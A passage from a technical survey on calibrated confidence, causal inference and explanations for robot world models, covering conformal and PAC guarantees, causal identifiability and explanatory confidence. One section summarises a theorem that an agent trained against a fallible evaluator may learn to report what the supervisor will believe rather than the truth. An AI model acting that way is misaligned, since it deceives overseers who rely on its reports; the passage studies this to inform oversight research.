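3. She sorts the errors. In centimetres, they are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 20.
4. She multiplies 19 + 1 by 1 − ε, rounds up if necessary, and gets 18. The 18th smallest error is 12 cm.
5. For the next push the network predicts 150 cm, so she reports 138 to 162 cm.

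The guarantee requires the 19 old pushes and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the 20 is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, and it can fall outside the interval only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20. The guarantee holds for any network, but a poor one gets wide intervals.

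The 90% is an average over the calibration pushes as well as the new one. A particular set of calibration pushes may happen to contain unusually small errors, which would make the interval too narrow. With 19 calibration pushes, the chance that the interval covers less than 90% of later pushes is 42%, and the chance that it covers less than 80% is 8%. A robot that calibrates once and then answers thousands of questions uses the same interval throughout, so any shortfall or excess in coverage persists.

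### Sets with a PAC guarantee

*PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) uses a second parameter, δ, to limit the probability that an unlucky data sample makes the guarantee fail. The method starts with a network that assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Networks tend to be overconfident on new data, so the method rescales these probabilities using one number fitted on a second dataset. The prediction set for a new case contains every outcome whose rescaled probability reaches a threshold.

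A third dataset of n fresh cases fixes the threshold. The prediction sets may miss the true outcome in at most k of these cases, where k is the largest number of errors at which the held-out test would still support an error rate of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the n cases, the sets then contain the true outcome in at least a fraction 1 − ε of later cases. This guarantee requires wider sets than the conformal method does. With 100 cases and ε = 0.1, the conformal interval may miss nine of the outcomes, but a PAC set with δ = 0.05 may miss only four.

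A standard learning bound would have failed even for this single threshold. In an image-labelling test with 20,000 fresh images, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, the bound adds 3.5 percentage points to the observed error. That addition alone exceeds the tolerance of 1 percentage point, so no threshold qualifies.

Park and colleagues also tested a learned dynamics model for the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The network predicted a mean and a variance for the next state, and they chained these predictions over 20 steps, adding up the variances. They then calibrated on 5,000 complete runs with the same ε and δ, which by this rule allows 22 misses. The guarantee covers all 20 states of a run together, so unlike the earlier bounds for plans, it doesn't require multiplying up a one-step error. Adding variances is only a rough approximation, but a poor one would have made the sets larger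 without invalidating the guarantee.

Such a set can support the explanation "the push would have failed" if every trajectory in it ends in failure. If some succeed, the set does not settle the question. The harder problem is that the guarantee covers only further runs of the one fixed policy that all the half-cheetah runs followed. A foil is usually a different policy, and Park and colleagues leave policy changes to future work. A developer can instead draw foils at random from the questions supervisors ask, run them in a simulator, and calibrate on those runs. The guarantee then holds on average for questions of that kind, although the misses may still cluster in one place, such as the dark aisles.

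### Intervals for a stated confidence

Some networks give a yes-or-no answer with a confidence, such as "the push will work, 93%". Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, check these confidences by sorting fresh cases into K bins by stated confidence and counting the correct answers in each. For each bin they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, the range of accuracies for which the observed count would be neither surprisingly high nor surprisingly low. Each interval has a probability of at most δ/K of missing the bin's true accuracy, so all K intervals contain the true accuracies with probability at least 1 − δ.

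With ten bins and δ = 0.05, the interval is 97% to 100% for a bin in which the network was right 200 times out of 200, and 74% to 100% for a bin in which it was right 20 times out of 20, even though the network may have stated 99% confidence in both.

The interval applies to the bin as a whole, which can mix easy daytime pushes with hard night-time ones. The guarantee assumes that the distribution stays the same, and the paper explicitly excludes changes caused by a reinforcement learning agent altering its behaviour.

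| Method | What it covers | What it guarantees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal interval | One step, or a whole trajectory if the error score covers one | Coverage of at least 1 − ε, averaged over calibration sets | Exchangeable cases |
| PAC prediction set | One step or a whole trajectory | Coverage of at least 1 − ε, with probability 1 − δ over the calibration set | Independent cases from one distribution |
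| Clopper–Pearson bins | Accuracy among answers with similar confidence | All intervals correct, with probability 1 − δ | Independent cases from one distribution |
| Ensemble disagreement | Any prediction | Nothing | None |

### Agreement between networks

Ensemble disagreement is popular because it needs no calibration data. A developer trains perhaps five networks from different random starting weights and treats a wide spread in their predictions as a warning. A narrow spread is much weaker evidence that the predictions are accurate than it looks.

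Suppose a push works exactly when a switch is on, and in all the training data a green light was on exactly when the switch was. Five linear models predict success as a weighted sum of the switch and light states. Gradient descent, the usual training method of repeated small corrections, always changes both weights by the same amount because the two inputs are always equal. Starting from weights near zero, every model ends with both weights near 0.5. Then the bulb fails while the switch is on. All five models give the push about a 50% chance of working, although it is certain to work. Their predictions differ only slightly, and those differences come from the random starting weights, not from the evidence.

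The members of an ensemble usually share their data and training method, so they can make the same mistake. This is most likely to matter for foils, which the training data cover least.

Disagreement between the networks can still be useful in a method that has a guarantee. The developer divides each calibration error by the ensemble's spread for that case, finds the 18th smallest ratio as before, and multiplies it by the spread for the new case to set the interval's width. The interval is narrow where the networks agree, and its average coverage is at least 90% even if the spread predicts the error poorly.

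### Confidence in generated video

A growing class of world models predicts the future as video, which makes a single error figure hard to interpret. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) presents C³, a method for video models that take a robot's actions as input. It adds a small network, called a probe, that uses the video model's internal features and the action to estimate confidence for small parts of each frame. The probe works in the model's compressed internal representation because repeatedly generating full video would take a lot of computation.

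*How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) uses a black-box method called S-QUBED to estimate uncertainty in models that generate video from text. It separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from a vague request or real randomness, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. An explainer needs this distinction because a model can make the same blurred prediction when a push might slip as when it has seen too few pushes, but the second problem can be fixed only with more data. To test calibration, the paper uses rank correlation, which checks whether videos with higher uncertainty tend to be less accurate. This is a fairly weak test, because a model that states 99% and 90% for events that happen 60% and 50% of the time still ranks them correctly, even though both probabilities are far too high.

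Neither kind of score is the probability that an event happened. Every patch showing the crate may look reliable even when the model is wrong about whether the crate cleared the door. A developer could check the model's predictions of that event directly and apply the Clopper–Pearson method to the results, counting each video as one case because neighbouring patches are far from independent.

### Readable laws and explanations from language models

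*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes OneLife, a system that models a version of the survival game Crafter as a program with explicit rules. A language model explores the game for a single episode, with no rewards or goals. For each change observed, a language model then writes a law, which is a short program with a precondition and an effect. An optimiser weights each law by how well it predicts the recorded changes.

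Khan and colleagues tested whether the learned model could distinguish legal outcomes from illegal ones. For each move, they mixed the true next state with altered states that broke a rule, such as one where a tool was made without the required materials, giving 7 to 11 candidates in total. OneLife gave the true state the highest probability in 18.7% of cases, against 10.8% for an earlier fitting method, PoE-World, and 8.5% for guessing. It beat PoE-World in 16 of 23 scenarios. Its average reciprocal rank was 0.479, so the true state was often near the top even when it wasn't first. Leaving out the weights made the predicted next states slightly more realistic but lowered the 18.7% to 13.0%, so realism is again a poor guide to whether a model has the rules right.

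OneLife also picked the better of two plans in all three scenarios tried, which would happen one time in eight by guessing. Khan and colleagues report these scores but no bound on the error of a law. It helps that a reader can inspect each law, but several laws may contribute to the prediction of the same fact, so a single law quoted as the reason may not have determined the prediction.

In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) use a frontier language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as what they call an explanatory world model. It reads a finished run and lists the earlier events that explain an outcome, with a weight for each. The name is a little misleading, since the model does not predict what an action would do. To train other agents, a program moves the reward for an outcome back to the events that the language model listed.

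The agents did learn better. On the harder level of WordCraft, a game of combining items, they scored almost as well as agents trained with the true recipes, while agents trained the ordinary way barely beat random play. In a simulated video recommender with a hidden rule for when a bored user leaves, a rule inferred by the language model raised average return from 3.8 to 6.7. When the researchers extended that rule to the user's full history, average return reached 13.2, compared with 15.7 for the true rule.

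These are measures of usefulness. Corcoll and colleagues point out that the inferred rule helped even though it did not exactly match the real one. They restrict the language model to events that occurred in the run, which prevents it from inventing events but not from naming false causes. They do not guarantee that an explanation is true. A stricter test in a game like Crafter would be to remove the cited event, rerun the episode and see whether the outcome changes.

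### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Some agents have no world model that anyone can inspect. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such an agent is competent at enough goals, its choices reveal the transition probabilities of its environment.

The method in effect offers the agent bets. Suppose a push from a certain state works 70% of the time. The questioner gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways: raise its arm now and then make 100 such pushes of which at most k work, or lower its arm now and then make 100 pushes of which more than k work. A perfect agent lowers its arm when k = 69, because the second way is more likely to succeed (55%), and raises it when k = 70, because the first way is then more likely (54%). The switch at 70 gives an estimate of (70 − ½)/100, or 69.5%. The agent's first movement shows which way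 it chose, so it doesn't have to make any of the pushes, and a binary search finds the switch in about seven questions.

Real agents are imperfect. Let r be the agent's failure rate: on every goal with up to n successive subgoals, it succeeds with at least 1 − r times the best possible probability. (Richens and colleagues write δ for r, but it is not the failure probability of a PAC guarantee.) Their theorem then says that the estimate P̂ of any transition probability P satisfies

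|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − r))).

The environment must have at least two actions, probabilities that never change, and finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The agent must see the full state and never choose at random. The bound involves no sampling, so it is certain under these assumptions.

A goal with 100 pushes has 201 subgoals, and for r = 0.1 the bound on the 70% push is 4.8 percentage points. Reducing the bound to one point requires a goal with about 2,300 pushes. The bound is less informative for rare events. For an accident with a probability of 0.1%, 201 subgoals give a margin of 0.33 points, over three times the probability, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about how likely the accident is. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the next step, even its perfect choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

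One experiment tested a simplified method on a single randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell from 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps and questioned with goals up to depth 10, to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000 steps and questioned up to depth 600. With only 500 training steps, greater depth reduced the error only to 0.155, presumably because the method was by then recovering the agents' own mistakes. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem gave no guarantee. However, these agents planned with an explicit learned model, which makes this a favourable case for the method.

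*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, if r is below ½. An agent that always tosses a fair coin between the two bets achieves half the best possible success rate, but nothing can be learned from its choices. For the 70% push, the margin grows from 4.8 to about 7.4 points. For deterministic agents, the paper also gives a method whose goals offer only two sequences of subgoals and whose error shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

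His theorem also covers agents that cannot see the full state, but he warns against reading much into this. The goals have no deadline, so after its first choice such an agent can act optimally by moving at random. A penalty for delay might make the result false. The goals also refer to the true states, and an agent whose goals refer only to its observations can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

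To use this for explanation, a developer needs an agent that accepts these unusual goals, and a robot trained only to carry crates does not. She also has to show that the agent is competent at them. The proof uses only a small family of goals, but measuring r requires knowing the best achievable success rate, and in an unmapped warehouse that rate is part of what she wants to find out.

A variant of the theorem avoids this by assuming only that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model. The same questions then recover that model, including its errors. In the earlier bypassed-switch example, the answers would show that the robot still expects a push to fail with the switch off, which explains how the robot plans but not how the warehouse works. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem shows the model is present in the agent's choices, but doesn't show that the agent uses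 it to plan.

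## What data cannot establish about causes and hidden structure

"The crate slipped because the fan was on" is a stronger claim than any prediction. It implies that the crate would probably have stayed put that evening with the fan off, which no log shows. A model can predict everything in the log perfectly and still be wrong about what would have happened with the fan off.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, set out three levels of question, which they credit to the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

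- An observational question is about what someone sees. How often do crates slip while the fan is running?
- An interventional question is about what follows when someone acts. How often would crates slip if a technician turned the fan on, whatever the conditions? Pearl writes this action as do(fan on).
- A counterfactual question is about a past event under a different action. This crate slipped with the fan running. Would it have slipped with the fan off?

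"Pushing needs the switch on" is an interventional claim, and "this push failed because the switch was off" is a counterfactual one.

### Two models that fit the same log

Suppose the robot's log records only whether a ceiling fan was running during each push and whether the crate slipped. The fan ran during half of the pushes, and the crate slipped in 80% of those and 20% of the others. At least two causal models would produce this log.

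In model A, the fan comes on at random half the time and blows dust onto the floor. Crates slip 80% of the time with the fan on and 20% with it off.

In model B, half of the pushes happen in humid air, and a sensor turns the fan on for exactly those pushes. Humidity makes the floor slippery, and the fan dries it. In humid air, crates slip 80% of the time with the fan on and would always slip with it off. In dry air, they slip 20% of the time with the fan off and would never slip with it on. The log does not record humidity.

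| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Slips when the fan happens to be on | 80% | 80% |
| Slips when the fan happens to be off | 20% | 20% |
| Slips if a technician turns the fan on | 80% | 40% |
| Slips if a technician turns the fan off | 20% | 60% |

Under model A the fan causes most of the slips, and under model B it prevents some of them. Any given log has the same probability under both models, so a longer log can't provide evidence for one over the other.

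An experiment with the fan would show which model is right, but it might not settle whether the fan made a particular crate slip. Suppose it confirms model A. Perhaps the crate slips only with the fan on in 60% of pushes, slips either way in 20%, and never slips in the other 20%. Then three quarters of the crates that slipped with the fan on would have stayed put with it off. Or perhaps the crate slips only with the fan on in 80% of pushes and only with it off in 20%, in which case all of them would have stayed put. No experiment can distinguish these two cases, because nobody can repeat the same push under both conditions. The probability that the fan made the difference for this crate could be anywhere from 75% to 100%.

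Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which patient records favor a drug that lowers overall survival. Of the patients who took the drug, 74% survived, against 32% of those who did not. If a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. Patients who took the drug had a higher survival rate because doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with a certain symptom, and only patients with a natural resistance to the disease develop that symptom.

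Bareinboim and colleagues generalize this point in the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that for almost every system of causal mechanisms, data from one level leave some questions at higher levels undetermined. "Almost every" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a system drawn at random has zero probability of being one. More data from the same level or more computing time cannot settle these questions, but outside knowledge can. This knowledge may take the form of a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. If the developer knew that nothing influences both the fan and the floor, they could rule out model B from the log alone.

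The gap can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems with n variables where a fixed-length description covers all the observational answers, but the interventional answers take on the order of n² bits, even with unlimited observational data. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies deterministic models that share one history but predict different results for an intervention, which is closer to the case of a robot's log.

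### Why no sample size is enough

Some algorithms infer causes from observations alone, but they rely on an assumption called faithfulness. Under this assumption, if two variables are independent, the reason is the causal structure and not two influences that happen to cancel.

Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, show how little this assumption gives in a finite sample. In their example, X is smoking, Y is a later disease, and Z is an unrecorded common cause. All three have a variance of 1, and

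X = aZ + noise, Y = bX + cZ + noise.

The correlation between smoking (X) and the disease (Y) is b + ac. With a = 0.9, c = −0.8 and b = 0.72, it is exactly zero, although smoking has a large effect on the disease. The faithfulness assumption rules out this exact cancellation but allows b = 0.7201, which gives a correlation of 0.0001. In a million samples, chance moves a correlation by about 0.001, so an algorithm would probably infer that smoking has no effect. Ten billion samples would be enough to correct this error, but even with that many, the algorithm would probably make the same error if b were 0.7200001.

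Under faithfulness, some procedures have a chance of a wrong answer that shrinks to zero for each fixed system as the data grow. A PAC guarantee requires a single sample size that works for every system. Robins and colleagues prove that no procedure can meet this requirement if a common cause may be hidden. They also prove that no valid confidence interval for the causal effect can reliably close in on the true value. Both results hold even if the order of events is known and the procedure may answer "no conclusion".

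One reply is that effects are unlikely to cancel almost perfectly. Robins and colleagues accept that a Bayesian with a fixed, smooth prior will converge on the truth, but the amount of data required then depends on the prior. Another reply is to make a stronger assumption. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) replaces faithfulness with a condition that also limits how nearly effects may cancel. A developer who uses such an estimator has to defend that condition for the warehouse on other grounds, because the log can't establish it.

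In the smoking example, recording every common cause would restore uniform guarantees, provided Z has only a few possible values. But even twenty yes/no causes can combine in over a million ways. Robins and colleagues warn that the guarantees are lost again if there are too many combinations for the sample size, unless the developer assumes some regularity across them.

### What an experiment adds

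Randomisation removes the difficulty. If a coin toss decides whether the fan runs, humidity can't influence it, so the difference between the two slip rates is the average causal effect. Robins and colleagues point out that uniform tests then exist, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size. With n pushes in each group, the observed difference is within t of the true effect, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

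n ≥ ln(2/δ) / t².

For t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 369 pushes with the fan on and 369 with it off. For the guarantee to cover the effects of all 20 facts together, the developer divides δ by 20 and needs 669 pushes per group, or 26,760 in total if she tests the facts one by one. If she can set all 20 by coin toss before each push, every push provides evidence about every fact, and about 1,400 pushes in total are enough.

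The guarantee requires independent trials, correct readings, and an experimenter who can set each fact without disturbing anything else that matters. The last condition is easy to violate. For example, a technician who opens a door to test "door open" may also let in humid air. The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the experiment.

A real cause can have an average effect of zero. Suppose two switches control one lamp, as on many staircases, so that flipping either switch always turns the lamp on or off. If the second switch is up half the time, moving the first switch up lights the lamp half the time and turns it off the other half, and these effects cancel on average. To find such a cause, the experimenter has to change one switch while holding the other fixed.

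### Experiments in a simulator

A robot with a simulator can do all of this easily. It can restore a saved state, change one fact and run the push again. If it also saves the random numbers the simulator used, it can repeat the same push with and without the change, and so answer the counterfactual question that no warehouse experiment could.

The answer is about the simulator, however. If engineers wrote the simulator and left out the humidity, no experiment inside it will show that humidity matters. A simulator learned from a log has a subtler problem. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, compare the result of seeing an action a in state s with the result of setting it. If u stands for the hidden conditions, then

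- seeing the action gives Σ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s, a),
- setting the action gives Σ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s),

where R is the reward and both sums run over u. The two agree if the hidden conditions have no influence on the choice of action. A robot that chooses its actions from the recorded facts alone meets this condition. A human operator may not.

Suppose half of the crates are heavy, but the log does not record weight. A push works for 90% of light crates and 30% of heavy ones. The operator can see which crates are heavy, and nine in ten of the crates she pushes are light. Pushes in the log succeed 84% of the time, but a robot that pushed crates regardless of weight would succeed 60% of the time. A simulator fitted to the log predicts 84%, and simulating a million pushes will still give about 84%.

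*Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (Yu and Inamura, 2026) proposes agents that treat each action, real or imagined, as an intervention and revise their causal model accordingly. This is sound for real actions that the agent chooses independently of hidden conditions, but imagined actions test only what the model already contains.

### Causal graphs learned for explanation

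In 2020, Madumal and colleagues introduced a causal approach to explaining reinforcement learning agents that uses a graph whose arrows are tied to the agent's actions. Experts had to draw the graph by hand (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026, *CausalXRL*), so its correctness depended on the experts.

*CausalXRL* learns the graph from recorded play, though experts still choose the features, such as the number of units of each type in a strategy game. For each pair of features, the method fits a sum of many small decision trees that uses the value of one feature to predict the change in the other, with the remaining features held fixed. It then compares the predictions for a high and a low value of the supposed cause, and draws an arrow if the central 95% of the estimated effects lie on one side of zero.

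Zhang and colleagues assume that the features include every relevant common cause, an assumption that model B violates. They had to add elapsed time as a feature because the method might otherwise link events that merely occur at the same stage of a game.

To test the method, they recorded 200 episodes from trained agents and predicted the agents' actions from the learned graph:

| Environment | Features | Accuracy of a decision tree | Accuracy of *CausalXRL* |
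|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 4 | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 8 | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel (table tennis for two) | 12 | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite (a strategy game) | 14 | 80.3% | 86.0% |

*CausalXRL* built its graphs in half a second or less, while two standard algorithms took up to 23 seconds. It tested the graphs by using them to predict actions, but this test is observational, and a graph with reversed arrows could pass it. The closest it came to an interventional test was a single simulated game, in which building more heavy units led to the loss of an enemy heavy unit, as the graph had predicted.

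Which arrows appear in the graph depends on the chosen threshold. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 90% to 95%, the arrow from enemy barracks to enemy heavy units disappeared, although barracks produce heavy units under the rules of the game. At 99%, the graph also lost the trade-off between the agent's own heavy and ranged units, which is part of their main worked example. The method also doesn't correct for the number of arrows tested. Fourteen features allow 182 arrows, so if the intervals behaved like ordinary 95% intervals, about nine arrows would appear even if no feature affected any other.

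In the user study, eight experienced players predicted what would happen next in a game. They answered 8 of 8 questions correctly with the causal graph and 4 of 8 with an alternative display, which gave feature-importance scores and access to earlier states. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. The players also rated the graph's explanations 4.75 out of 5 for consistency with the agents' strategies, but nobody had checked the graph's individual arrows against the game's rules.

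The paper states that its method depends on features chosen by experts and is difficult to scale to hundreds of variables. It describes the graphs as stand-ins for the agent's behaviour, not as accounts of the agent's internal reasoning. Neither this method nor the 2020 one bounds the probability that an arrow is wrong. If the developer has only recorded play and there may be a hidden cause, the result of Robins and colleagues rules out such a bound unless the developer makes stronger assumptions.

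### Rules that are too hard to find

Even a developer who cares only about prediction may be unable to find the right rule in reasonable time. Kearns and Valiant proved in 1989 that if certain problems behind public-key encryption are hard, such as factoring large numbers, no efficient algorithm can learn Boolean formulas or finite automata from random examples, or even do noticeably better than guessing. Boolean formulas combine facts with "and", "or" and "not". Finite automata are machines with a limited number of internal states that change with each input, such as a door controller with hidden modes. Both can carry out part of a decryption. Anyone can produce labelled examples of that step by encrypting messages with the public key, so an algorithm that learned from them could break the encryption.

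For explanations, the important case is a rule in disjunctive normal form (DNF), a list of alternatives such as "switch on and lights on, or override held". Pitt and Valiant showed in 1988 that learning a rule with a fixed number of alternatives is computationally hard, even for two alternatives, if the answer must be written in the same form. Learning only to predict is easier, because a rule with three alternatives can be multiplied out into a list of clauses with at most three conditions each, and the strike-out method learns such lists quickly. But with 20 facts there are 9,920 possible clauses, so the learned list can contain hundreds, which is too many for a supervisor to read.

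Even prediction seems to be computationally hard when the number of alternatives is unlimited. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz derived this in 2016 from an unproven assumption about random logic puzzles, and decades of work have not produced an efficient algorithm.

These results describe how computation grows with problem size, so they don't rule out solving small cases. With 20 facts, there are about 49 million rules made of two alternatives with up to three conditions each, and a computer can try them all. With 200 facts, there are about 56 trillion such rules.

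### Learning hidden states by asking

Automata become learnable if the learner can choose its own experiments. Dana Angluin's algorithm L*, published in 1987, uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner requests the outcome of one input sequence, such as whether a series of commands opens the door. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton and finds out whether it is correct. If it is not, the learner receives a sequence on which it fails.

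L* keeps a table with a row for each command sequence and a column for each follow-up. If two sequences give the same results for every follow-up tried, L* treats them as leading to the same hidden state. (The compression and distinction tests of Vafa and colleagues use the same idea.) Once the table is complete, L* proposes an automaton. Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so L* needs at most n proposals to learn a controller with n states.

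Nobody in a warehouse can answer an equivalence query, so the PAC version replaces it with random tests. It checks the i-th proposal on

(ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2) / ε

random sequences and stops if the automaton predicts them all. This spreads δ over the rounds in the same way as the algorithm of Ashok and colleagues. For a controller with 50 states and ε = δ = 0.05, the first proposal takes 74 sequences, the fiftieth takes 754, and all fifty together take about 20,700. The membership queries come on top of that.

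The robot must be able to reset the controller and run any sequence, which usually requires a simulator. Even then, it can miss rare behaviour. If a door opens only after one particular series of eight commands, each chosen from ten, a random series of eight opens it once in 100 million tries. An automaton in which the door never opens would easily meet the PAC guarantee, but the explanation "no commands will open this door" would be false. Angluin and Kharitonov later showed that general Boolean formulas stay hard to learn even with membership queries, under similar cryptographic assumptions.

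### Asking the agent itself

A capable agent may already have the causal model that the developer wants. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that performs nearly optimally under every change in conditions must have learned a nearly correct causal model. The developer might then train the agent to answer questions using that model.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) examine this plan in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, where they call an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if it is the most probable answer under the agent's own model. If the agent's observations are enough to determine the right answer, a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are also truthful. Rewarding correct answers would then reward honesty, but someone has to judge which answers are correct.

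Suppose a supervisor trains the robot to answer "Is the switch on?" and checks each answer by looking at a green light beside the switch. Sometimes the bulb fails while the switch is on, and the robot can tell. The supervisor then believes the switch is off, so the robot earns its reward by answering "off". Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is dishonest, because it reports what the evaluator will believe. If the agent can't predict the mistakes, honesty may still be optimal.

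The main theorem covers the case in which the bulb never fails during training. In that case, an honest robot gives the same answers and earns the same rewards as one that reports what the supervisor will believe. The two differ only when a bulb fails later. A training method that selects agents only by how well they do in training may produce either one, so even perfect feedback throughout training does not guarantee an honest agent.

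The proof assumes that the evaluator is wrong in at least one situation outside the training distribution, which is hard to dispute. It also assumes that the training method does not favour any agent over another that performs equally well in training. This assumption is less secure because real training methods favour some solutions over others, though nobody has shown that they favour honest ones. The theorem rules out certainty but does not give the probability of ending up with a dishonest agent. A PAC guarantee on the robot's answers could hold for both robots, since they differ only under distribution shift.

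The result about predictable mistakes also requires that the best policy depend on the circumstances and that the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward. Friedl and colleagues assume throughout that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables and that the agent never misreads its own observations. Their theorems concern training that depends only on behaviour, and they suggest feedback based on the agent's internals as a possible way forward.

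The theorem also covers only questions about the value of a single variable, such as whether the switch is on. The paper leaves questions about causal structure, such as "Why did the push fail?", to later work. Those questions are unlikely to be easier, because an evaluator who can misjudge whether the switch is on can also misjudge why the push failed.

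## Putting a confidence on a single explanation

A developer who can't rely on the robot to report its reasons honestly can still work out how strongly its trial runs support one claim. A supervisor who is told that the robot can push only when the switch is on doesn't need to know how well the robot models its other nine actions. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore compute a probability for that claim alone, which they call its explanatory confidence.

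Scoring the whole model would be slower and less informative. Learning every action takes many samples when there are many actions. The resulting "loose" PAC guarantee also gives the same ε and δ to the claims about the switch and the aisle lights, although the evidence for them is very different.

### From a user's words to a list of candidates

The method starts with the words people use for the task. Six graduate students played the Sokoban game with a switch and then described what they thought mattered for particular actions, naming 25 distinct concepts. Sreedharan and colleagues kept the 18 that came up most often in play and trained a classifier for each on example states. For Montezuma's Revenge, they wrote ten concepts per screen themselves. In both games they added the negation of every concept, because a precondition can be the absence of something, such as a skull on the left.

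When a user proposes a foil, the software runs it in the simulator up to the first action that fails. Only facts that are false at that moment can explain the failure, so they become the candidates. The software then tries the failing action in sampled states near the plan and the foil. Each success is evidence against the candidates that were false in that state and for those that were true.

The search ignores failed trials, although, as with version spaces, one well-chosen failure can prove that a push needs a particular fact.

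### How each success changes the odds

Suppose for now that every reading is correct. A real precondition is then present at every successful push. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that an irrelevant fact is present at a successful push exactly as often as in any other sampled state. Call that overall frequency p, and let π be the probability, before the trial, that the fact is a precondition. After one success with the fact present, Bayes' rule gives

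P(not a precondition) = p(1 − π) / (p(1 − π) + π).

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each such success multiplies the odds by 1/p, so after n of them

odds = π / (1 − π) × (1/p)^n.

If the developer expects about one of the robot's 20 facts to matter for pushing, a reasonable prior for each is 1/20, or odds of 1 to 19. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the trials have to multiply the odds by 361.

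| How often the fact holds overall | Successful pushes needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 56 |
| 99% | 586 |
| 99.9% | 5,886 |

In the earlier example, both the switch and the aisle lights were on in all 100 successful pushes. The switch is on in half of all states, so confidence in the switch is almost exactly 100%. The lights are on in 99.9% of states, so confidence in them rises only from 5% to 5.5%.

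The number of pushes also depends on the prior. A prior of one half instead of 1/20 roughly halves the figures in the second and fourth rows, to 28 and 2,943 pushes, so a developer who reports a confidence should also report the prior.

### When the classifier misreads a fact

A success with the switch apparently off may be a misreading, so it should lower the odds of "pushing needs the switch on" without ruling the claim out. Let h be the chance that the classifier reports a fact that is present, and f the chance that it reports a fact that is absent. At a successful push,

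- a reading of "present" multiplies the odds by h / (hp + f(1 − p)),
- a reading of "absent" multiplies them by (1 − h) / ((1 − h)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)).

Suppose the classifier misreads the switch 0.54% of the time, whether the switch is on or off, which was the average error in the Sokoban game. Each "on" reading then multiplies the odds by 1.99 instead of 2, and each "off" reading divides them by about 93. If the classifier misreads the switch once, the robot needs 16 "on" readings instead of nine to reach 95% confidence.

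The same error rate does more harm to a claim about a common fact. For a true precondition that holds in 99% of states, each correct reading raises the odds by only 1%, and it takes 104 to offset one misreading. On average, the robot needs about 1,360 successful pushes instead of 586.

To save time, the search permanently drops a candidate once its probability falls below 1%. With a prior of 1/20, it drops the true precondition if the classifier misreads the switch at any of the first five successes. The chance of this is 2.7%. A developer can avoid it by keeping all the candidates until the sampling ends.

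### Claims about cost

Sometimes the foil works but costs more than the plan. The explanation then gives a minimum cost for an action, such as "pushing on a wet floor uses at least 10 units of charge". Sreedharan and colleagues define an abstract cost function, which gives the lowest cost of an action over all the states that contain the named facts. For each step of the foil, the search looks for a small set of facts such that these lowest costs add up to more than the cost of the plan. In their illustration from Montezuma's Revenge, the plan costs 20 and attacking the skull costs at least 500, so that single step is enough to show that the foil costs more.

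The update works the same way as for preconditions. If the wet floor makes no difference, a push there costs at least 10 units with the same probability, q, as any other push. Each push on a wet floor that does cost at least 10 units therefore multiplies the odds of the claim by 1/q. Raising confidence in the claim from 5% to 95% takes four such observations if q is 20% and 56 if q is 90%.

The software estimates the lowest cost from samples, so if the readings are correct, the estimate can be too high but never too low. A single push on a wet floor at a cost below the estimate would disprove the claim. When the readings are noisy, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest rounding the observed costs down. This makes the claim weaker but less likely to be wrong, although the explanation may need more facts to show that the foil was worse.

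### What the experiments found

Confidence in the four correct explanations for Montezuma's Revenge differed considerably between screens. The appendix gives a mean of 0.504 for the three foils on the first screen, whose preconditions were negative conditions that often hold, such as not standing on the left ledge, and 0.860 for the foil on the fourth screen. The 0.511 mentioned earlier comes from the main text. In Sokoban, the average confidence was 0.9996 for the game with a switch and 0.998 for the one in which certain cells increased the penalty for pushing.

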